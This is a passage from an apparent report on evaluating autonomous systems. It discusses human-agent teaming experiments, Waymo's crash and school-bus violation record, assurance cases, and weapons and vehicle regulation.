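For *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues recruited 60 people, aged 18 to 32, through the University of Central Florida. After about an hour and a half of training, each participant guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions. They also watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from a commander and answered questions about the situation. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes in all, six of them wrong. The commander's messages and the map gave everyone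 enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
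|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The acceptance shares can be calculated from the first two rows. RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time, and only the middle group accepted its suggestions about that often. The group without reasons made only about two more correct decisions than it would have by accepting every suggestion.

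The middle group also reported the least trust. A manufacturer that chose its display based on questionnaire answers would have picked the third display, whose users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the middle group.

Sparrow and colleagues describe a RoboLeader experiment with the same three levels and conclude that the middle one gave the most efficient joint performance. The evidence is good for wrong acceptances but weaker for correct decisions overall, where the middle group's lead over the third could have been chance and its lead over the first was only borderline significant. The extra detail evidently did not harm everyone, since half of the 12 perfect scores came from the third group.

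The third display changed the kind of information as well as the amount. Knowing that a report is four hours old doesn't tell an operator whether the threat is still there, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent. Their companion paper on eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), suggests it is more likely that the information overwhelmed them. If so, operators need a simpler display or less to do, whereas if they were complacent, they need a reason to check.

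In a second experiment, participants could also see possible hazards on the alternative route. Here, explanations had little effect on over-reliance, and differences between individuals mattered more. The best amount of explanation seems to depend on what else the operator can see, so testers cannot assume that a middle amount will suit another system.

### Awareness and workload

Testers usually measure trust together with situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. They can infer awareness from operators' behaviour, ask operators to rate their own, or ask them factual questions during the exercise and check the answers.

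*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) warns against inferring awareness from performance alone, since an operator can do well without it. The article reports that a popular self-rating questionnaire predicts mission performance only weakly and does not predict how well people answer factual questions. Factual questions are better evidence, but testers often have to pause the exercise to ask them, which makes it less realistic. The article also cites an older experiment in which factual questions showed that operators monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those working with partial automation or none.

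The RoboLeader researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and satisfaction with one's own performance. They also tracked participants' pupils and gaze. Neither method showed a clear difference in overall workload between the groups, so a tester who measured only workload would have missed the difference in over-reliance.

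A tester who relied on measures of awareness could also have been misled. The third group answered questions about its surroundings better than the middle group did, even though it accepted more wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants watched their surroundings and so paid less attention to the route.

### Taking and returning control

People can take a decision back from a machine by rejecting its suggestion. In the first RoboLeader experiment, correct rejections took an average of 7.5 seconds in the first two groups and 8.1 in the third. These times are a rough guide at best. The simulation paused while participants decided, and the researchers' combined average for the same decisions, three to four seconds, cannot be correct because it is lower than both their average for right answers and their average for wrong ones.

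Even a rough figure for how long people take to overrule a system is useful for planning a handover. A delivery vehicle travelling at 15 mph covers 40 metres in about six seconds. If it detects a mattress 40 metres ahead, calls the supervisor and keeps going, it will reach the mattress before a typical participant would have overruled it. People may react faster in an emergency, but a supervisor who is busy with another vehicle may take much longer. The vehicle should therefore slow down before it calls, or be able to stop safely without an answer.

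How control passes between the person and the system also matters. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress and could automate one task when the workload became too high.

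Each aviator tried all four combinations of two displays and two kinds of handover. The "transparent" display explained what the automation was doing and why, while the "opaque" one gave less context. The software either recommended automating a task and let the aviator decide (a voluntary handover) or took over the task itself (a forced handover).

The transparent display increased aviators' workload (p ≈ 0.002) and did not by itself increase trust. Aviators also understood and anticipated events better with the opaque display. The researchers had predicted that the transparent display would reduce workload, improve awareness and increase trust. Voluntary handovers helped aviators keep track of the situation and rely on the automation more appropriately. Overall, results were best with the opaque display and voluntary handovers, and worst with the transparent display and forced handovers.

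This appears to contradict the first RoboLeader experiment, in which giving a reason helped. The results may differ because of what people could do with the explanation. A RoboLeader participant could check "possible bomb" against a message that the road was clear, and so discover that the suggestion was wrong. The aviators were already handling four tasks, and the explanation gave them more to read.

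Designers might avoid that drawback by explaining the machine beforehand. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. When the instructions described which features of the situation the aid used, participants followed its advice more often and performed better. Following advice more often helps only if people had been rejecting too much good advice, whereas the main problem with RoboLeader was that people accepted bad advice.

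Voluntary handovers are also limited because they require someone who can respond. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the argument that forced handovers can be vital for safety when an operator is incapacitated or slow to react. A concept of operations could use voluntary handovers by default and forced ones after a deadline, but testers would need to test the deadline too.

### How to assess a concept of operations

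Larwood and colleagues propose a way to look for failures in human-machine teams while the design is still easy to change. Analysts draw the decisions of the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then examine every point where something passes between them. Combined with the measurements above, this gives testers a procedure:

1. List every handover of information or control, in both directions.
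2. Write down what each side must know at that point, and by when.
3. Ask how the exchange could fail. The machine's output might be wrong, unstable, overconfident or unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The person might ignore good output (disuse) or rely on output she should not (misuse).
4. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.
5. Run the exchange with the people who will do the job, or close substitutes, and record both sides.
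6. Change the division of work and run it again.

For the delivery vehicle and its supervisor, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Handover | Supervisor must know | Vehicle must know | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle calls for help with a mattress | What is in the road, who is nearby, and what the vehicle will do without an answer | Whether anyone has taken the call | Before the vehicle can no longer stop short of the mattress |
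| Supervisor approves a path around it | Whether the cyclist has moved since the last picture | Which path she approved and when the approval expires | Before the gap closes |
| Supervisor returns control | Whether the vehicle has accepted it | What she changed while she was in charge | Before the vehicle moves off |

The third step shows how one fault can lead to opposite behaviour. In the air traffic control example, unstable output could repeatedly give a controller recommendations she can't understand, and she may start to ignore them all or accept them anyway. Designers could make the system change its recommendation only when the new one is better by a set margin, although the controller would then sometimes see a slightly outdated plan. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which might catch either habit early.

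Sparrow and colleagues recommend measuring the person's trust, reliance, awareness and workload during the exchange. They also recommend measuring how accurately the machine interprets the person's behaviour, how clearly it conveys its decisions and whether it does so at the right time. If a vehicle treats an unanswered call as answered, it is wrong about its supervisor, which can be as dangerous as being wrong about the road. Testers should also include some wrong recommendations, because they can't distinguish over-reliance from calibrated trust until the machine makes a mistake.

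The last step can take a long time. Three staffing levels, two kinds of handover and two displays make 12 combinations, which would take each supervisor six hours at half an hour per combination. Testers can start with the combinations that appear most dangerous from the first four steps. The air traffic control system is an invented example, so it is not evidence that the analysis finds more failures than ordinary safety methods would.

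### From the laboratory to the job

The RoboLeader participants were mostly young adults who completed 90 minutes of missions. Soldiers who use such an agent for months might learn its weaknesses or stop checking it. The Army aviators were much closer to the real operators, but they did a simplified desktop task instead of flying. The workload estimates that triggered the automation came from a model of the tasks, because it is still too difficult to measure workload reliably from a pilot's physiological signals.

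The machines' high error rates are a further problem. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. If it had been wrong once in 1,000 suggestions, a participant who received 18 would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing an error, and all 60 participants together would have seen about one. Researchers need frequent errors to have anything to measure, but such errors make people suspicious. Wright and colleagues note that consistently reliable systems encourage over-trust. People who were properly sceptical of an error-prone machine in the laboratory may therefore still rely too heavily on a reliable one in service.

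A general theory could help testers carry results from one system to another. In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues found that researchers knew which quantities to measure but had no theory for assessing decision quality beyond a specific scenario. The later work does not appear to supply one. Vogl and colleagues' experiment contradicted the predictions they had drawn from established ideas about transparency, and they describe guidance on designing handovers as underdeveloped. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed method for tracing a failure through a team, because the analysis depends on the system. For now, a developer who changes the display, the staffing or the machine's error rate has to test the team again.

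## What the record of systems in service shows

Experiments on volunteers and simulated traffic are substitutes for real use. A system in service meets rain, cyclists and mattresses on the road as often as they really occur, so testers do not have to estimate their frequency. This answers IDA's objection that testers cannot sample conditions fairly, but only while the system operates in the same places with the same software.

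Driverless taxis have the best-documented record, and most of it comes from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. In 2020 its cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted more than 270 million such miles in five metropolitan areas.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of these miles with human driving. The study is peer-reviewed but comes from Waymo. Its benchmark combines state mileage figures with police-reported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

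Comparisons of driverless and human crash rates have to allow for crashes that people never report. Police hear of fewer than half of American crashes, whereas driverless-car companies had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about almost any contact. Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' figures.

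In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of incidents reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways, which Waymo did not use at the time.

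| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
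| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile. Where the interval includes 1, as it does for cyclists, the data cannot show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but a few different decisions would not change the overall result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Its count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they set aside. Across all companies, 16% of the dismissed incidents had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's dismissed incidents were reportable, its crash rate would still be about 44% lower than that of human drivers.

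The choice of roads is a more serious weakness. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for this. The San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human benchmark in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The injury figure slightly favors Waymo because about half of its crashed cars had no one inside who could be injured.

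Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, so the age of the average American car explains little of the difference.

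All these rates rely on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this by comparing only the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage. It cannot measure how safe the cars are, but its findings are consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues. The studies cover much of the same driving, so they test the methods more than they add new evidence about the cars. Even so, errors are unlikely to have produced such large reductions by every method. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

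### Deaths and other rare outcomes

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance on average, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a one in three chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, the record rules out only fatal-crash rates more than about 2.7 times the human rate.

Waymo has since driven much further, and its figures to June 2026 cover 270 million miles. It reports 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 57 such crashes over the same distance. If the benchmark is fair, this is ample mileage for comparing rates of these crashes. Waymo also reports 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries, while the three crashes in the IIHS study were too few to settle whether there was a reduction.

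But this category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the IIHS study's human rate, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 270 million miles. Waymo's cars would have to have been in no more than one to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. These counts include every fatal crash a car is involved in, so a single speeding driver who runs into a waiting taxi could change the conclusion. Even Waymo, the company with the most miles, is therefore only beginning to have enough data to show an advantage over human drivers in fatal crashes.

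### Driving past stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street at the time.

Waymo explained the fault to regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to clear the path. In IDA's terms this was a failure of reasoning, since the car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it.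 The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so to find the fault the developers would have had to test the old feature with the new predictions beside a school bus.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Topka asked Waymo whether it had complied. The district said Waymo refused. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated.

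The crash statistics could not have revealed this fault. The IIHS data end eight months before the release, and later data would not have shown it either, because according to Waymo the violations caused no collisions. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog, 2026) points out that a study of collisions does not count cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Even an injury might have gone unnoticed in the statistics. Waymo's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes, an 82% reduction, implies that it had about 185, so hitting one child beside a bus would have raised the total only to about 186.

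People who favour judging by results can fairly answer that the violations were results too. Cameras on the buses recorded them, and anyone could count them without seeing the software, though somebody had to decide to do so. The engineers then used their access to the software's internal decisions to work out why the cars moved off, which a count of violations could not show.

Waymo's safety chief maintained that its cars were still better than human drivers around school buses. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he mentioned that the Austin district had once recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how much people drove. IIHS puts human driving in the Austin area at 9.4 billion miles in 2024, excluding freeways, which would mean roughly one violation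 per million miles. Waymo had at least 24 violations by late January. To match the human rate, it would have needed to drive about 23 million miles in Austin between the start of the school year and then, nearly a fifth of what it drove in all its cities in 2025. This estimate is crude, and the figure would be about 11 million if only half the area's driving took place where the district's buses run. The best measure would be violations per bus encountered, but Waymo said only that it had thousands of encounters a week.

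### After the repair

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding.

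Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The car had behaved better than any of them until a human remote assistant gave it wrong information. The November update had addressed a different cause of the violation.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

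Waymo issued other recalls in 2026 for faults that appear only in particular conditions. According to NHTSA, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. NHTSA also reports that the cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, and that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution. These faults are compatible with the finding that the cars crash less often, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle a particular situation worse than almost any human driver would.

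### Why results might be enough

Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS study, compared with about 74 expected at the human rate. This finding holds even though nobody at IIHS examined Waymo's software. A regulator who kept such cars off the road until someone could explain their decisions would be accepting the extra injuries.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without an agreed explanation of how it works. The justification in both cases was evidence that the drug helped. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to produce and verify good results can matter more than the ability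 to explain them. A plausible explanation can even lead doctors to adopt a treatment that does not work.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask whether critics hold machines to a double standard. They review evidence that people are often poor at identifying what influenced their own decisions, yet society lets people drive, diagnose illness and pass sentence. When we ask a person to justify a decision, we expect reasons and goals, not a description of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine.

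A driving test can be short because the examiner assumes the candidate has common sense, including the knowledge that a stopped school bus means children are nearby. The school-bus fault shows why testers cannot assume a machine has that common sense, since few licensed drivers would think it polite to drive past a bus that is loading children.

People also fail more or less independently, so one driver's misunderstanding of the law on school buses doesn't spread to other drivers. In contrast, Waymo estimated that 100% of its 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, which they had all received through a software release. The same uniformity helped with the repair, which reached the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. This uniformity may be beneficial overall when faults are frequent and minor, but not if the first sign of a fault is a hundred simultaneous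 crashes.

The last reply is that people can be questioned. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong point here, because a driver may be sincere but wrong about why she acted as she did. It may be easier to find out why a machine with good logs acted than why a person did. "It judged that it was blocking the bus" is the sort of explanation Zerilli and colleagues would accept, and Waymo's engineers could produce it only by examining the software's decisions. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to demands to interpret every number in a network, but much less so to IDA's proposal that perception, reasoning and selection be expressed in terms people can understand.

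London's comparison with medicine also supports less than it might seem to, because regulators normally see a drug's trials before they approve it, and the drug does not change afterwards. London would limit machine-learning systems to the tasks for which someone has verified their accuracy. For driverless cars, this would exclude new cities, freeways and untested software until each had its own results.

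### Decisions that cannot wait for a record

Waymo's record could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow driverless taxis in 2020. Over the 74,000 miles its cars drove that year, human drivers in Phoenix would have had, on average, about a third of a police-reported crash, so a regulator could have learned almost nothing from a year without one. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet has to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo passed that distance only in 2025. Whoever approves the first vehicles has to rely on other evidence, and the public is exposed to the risk while the record accumulates. A good record is more useful for deciding whether an existing service should continue or grow.

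The record also comes from one operator, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because most publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to. They counted 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise's taxis that they judged possibly serious enough to report to the police, but could not convert that count into a rate. They warn that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo's own future locations.

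There is hardly any field data of this kind for weapons. Even if all nine of Patriot's engagements of enemy missiles in Iraq had been certain successes, a failure rate of more than one in four would still have been compatible with the evidence. The next war may be against a different enemy, who has had years to study how the system behaved in the last one. Investigators may also be unable to establish what a weapon hit, and there are no insurers or traffic police to collect the data independently. The Department of Defense's guidance is meant for systems used in high-intensity combat as well as in peacetime, and it extends testing past acceptance into operations. Years of peacetime patrols can show whether an armed drone navigates reliably, but they provide very little evidence of how it chooses targets under attack.

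The same problem affects any system built for emergencies. A robot built to shut down a damaged reactor might spend 20 years in service without ever having to decide whether to shut one down.

### Systems that keep learning

Field data describe the system that produced them. If a machine keeps learning in service, it gradually becomes a different system, as it would immediately after an update. Sparrow and colleagues note that it is hard even to predict what states such machines might reach.

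Suppose the delivery vehicle learns from every object it drives over. After 400 plastic bags and piles of wet leaves, none of which did any damage, it may learn that flat grey things are harmless. Its score on the usual route improves because it brakes less often, but it may also fail to brake for a mattress.

Under IDA's compromise, people would examine such a lesson before the machine could act on it. For the delivery vehicle, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded scenes and look at the cases where their decisions differ. If there are 30, a person can review every one. Say the new version is right in 24 and the old one in six. The average has improved, but if one of the six involves a cyclist lying in the road, the reviewers should reject the change. The review would not cover scenes that nobody has recorded.

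Sparrow and colleagues say that testers must assess the learning algorithm itself as well as review each lesson, whether or not the machine is allowed to act on what it learns. They expect most such systems to learn during development, when testers can study how well the algorithm learns and how it behaves. That knowledge should carry over to learning in service. For instance, testers would need to measure whether new lessons damage old skills, and how few misleading examples, perhaps supplied by an enemy, it takes to teach the machine something false.

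A fleet's developers would also have to decide whether its machines learn together or separately. If 50 delivery vehicles share everything they learn, they also share their mistakes. Vehicles that learn separately are less likely to fail in the same way, but they become 50 different systems. A million failure-free miles across a fleet with identical software supports the claim that the failure rate is at most about one in 330,000 miles. If the same miles are divided equally among 50 vehicles that have diverged, they support a limit of only about one failure in 6,700 miles for each vehicle.

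Human control over changes does not guarantee that they will work as intended. In Waymo's August 2025 release, engineers deliberately changed the prediction method, and the new method interacted badly with an existing feature. People reviewing changes that a system had learned on its own would face the same difficulty, and no engineer would have written those changes or be able to explain their purpose.

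Review also takes time, which is a problem for one of the uses that interests the military most. Sparrow and colleagues report that the Department of Defense wants systems that learn in service to defend against cyberattacks, because the threats may change too fast for humans to command the defence. Requiring approval for each change a system learns would remove the speed that was the reason for letting it learn. Designers might allow some responses without review, such as isolating a single computer for ten minutes, and require review for those that could do more damage. Testers would then have to show that these limits hold whatever the system learns, and that an attacker cannot do serious harm by repeatedly provoking the permitted responses.

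## How testers and regulators decide that the evidence is enough

Whoever approves an autonomous system has to combine very different kinds of evidence. For the delivery vehicle, this might include a proof about its brakes, 30,000 incident-free miles, an audit of its training photographs and a week of trials with remote supervisors. Because these can't be added together into a score, engineers set them out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting.

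In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) prefers such arguments to vague promises to "build in" trust. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and people dependably use it correctly. A car whose driver must act suddenly after hours of boredom fails the last condition, however good its software is. Tate compares machine learning with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

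### A small assurance case

Suppose a company wants to run ten delivery vehicles, with nobody aboard, on the roads of a business park. Its engineers might claim that the vehicles will injure someone no more than once in two million miles if they stay on those roads, run only in daylight, go no faster than 15 mph and have one remote supervisor for every two vehicles. Each condition reduces what the engineers have to show. For example, they don't need evidence about motorways or darkness.

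By the 3/n rule, the company would need to drive six million miles without an injury to show this from results alone. Ten vehicles each driving 50 miles a day would take about 33 years. The engineers therefore divide the claim into smaller ones that they can support separately.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects people and objects in time to stop | Track tests, logs compared with ground truth, an audit of the training data | It has never met debris on wet asphalt |
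| It responds safely to what it detects | Simulator searches, replayed decisions | Real cyclists swerve more than the simulated ones |
| Supervisors answer before the vehicle needs them | Timed trials with the staff who will do the job | In the trials, each supervisor had only one vehicle |
| The vehicle stays within the claimed area and conditions | A proof that the software stops at the boundary, tests of the speed limit | A map error puts part of a public road inside the boundary |

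The doubt about wet asphalt doesn't show that the vehicle will hit a mattress in the rain, but the engineers can't rely on the claim about detection until they have dealt with it. They could put debris on a wet track, where 300 independent runs without a miss would support a claim that the vehicle misses debris in no more than about 1% of such runs. They could add wet scenes to the training data, but would then have to check which of their earlier results still hold for the retrained software. They could also limit the top claim to dry roads, which removes the doubt but adds a sub-claim that the vehicle can recognise a wet road and stop operating.

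Trials could also overstate how well supervisors perform. Tate describes AI aids for reading medical images that helped doctors detect cancer in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice, the aids raised costs without improving detection, possibly because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Supervisors might likewise answer calls faster during a trial than in routine work months later.

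Small doubts also add up. If there is a 5% chance that each of the four sub-claims is false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. To keep the total below 5% without assuming that the doubts are independent, the engineers would have to reduce them to an average of about 1.25% each.

Even then, the sub-claims may not cover everything. No sub-claim in the table deals with what the vehicle does after a collision, which was when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, or with an attacker who takes over the supervisor's connection. A reviewer who checks only the evidence for each sub-claim will miss both gaps, so she also has to ask whether the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

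### Whose confidence counts

Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. A range safety officer may accept much weaker evidence before letting the delivery vehicle onto a fenced track than a city would before letting it onto a street.

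People also want different things from the evidence. The manufacturer needs to know that its legal liability is acceptable, the regulator that the vehicle complies with the law, and the public that sharing the road with it is safe. When American Airlines brought the redesigned Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

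He concludes that engineers already have the methods and software tools to assure autonomous systems. This seems too optimistic where failures must be very rare. The tools help engineers organise an argument and find its gaps, but somebody still has to supply the missing evidence. Processes such as AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance supply some of it for machine-learning components, and recordings of a system's internal decisions supply more.

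### Rules for weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. The version issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials in addition to good test results. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the officials must approve a covered system before formal development starts and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

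The early review lets officials reject a concept of operations before anyone spends years building the system. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need", when testers are also likely to have had the least time. The directive also exempts some systems, including human-supervised defences of bases and ships against sudden attacks. That exemption would probably cover a system like Patriot, whose crews had too little time and training to question its labels.

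Outsiders have little basis for judging how well the reviews work. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials often demand more evidence or approve nearly everything.

### Rules for vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider, and requires an independent assessor to review the safety case. It does not set a minimum number of test miles, a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk.

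UL 4600 also asks developers to monitor whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. Suppose the engineers claim that the delivery vehicle detects every pedestrian from at least 20 metres away. They can count how often a pedestrian first appears in the world model at a shorter distance. Each case is evidence against the claim, even if the vehicle stops in time.

International rules are moving the same way. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two instruments on automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal force. One is a UN regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The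 other is a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to write into their own law.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the rules an expected start date about a month after their adoption. The binding regulation will take longer because the United Nations (2026), in a notice dated 30 July, gave governments six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. American regulators have made no commitment. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the template and noted that a country can incorporate all of it, part of it or none, as long as it gives a reason for refusing.

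Both instruments require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life. It must also record safety data in the vehicle and report serious events. Inside Global Tech adds that regulators will audit the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. An existing European Union regulation for fully automated vehicles cites the systems' complexity as a reason for going beyond tests.

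Experts can disagree about what the standard of "a competent and careful human driver" requires, as Exponent and Koopman did over the Cruise crash. The list of those to be protected was also open to argument. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one organisation asked the drafters to count animals as road users, and some experts wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects.

Guidance on what evidence to submit was still a draft after the vote and was due for more revision in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Without final guidance, one authority could accept a safety case that another would reject, which matters because countries that apply the UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First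 UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

### Limiting what the machine can do

Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions they have to justify by using runtime assurance, in which a monitor takes over when the system nears a safety limit. If they can verify the monitor, they don't have to prove as much about the system it guards. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that autonomous systems will face situations that nobody anticipated, so assurance may have to continue while they run.

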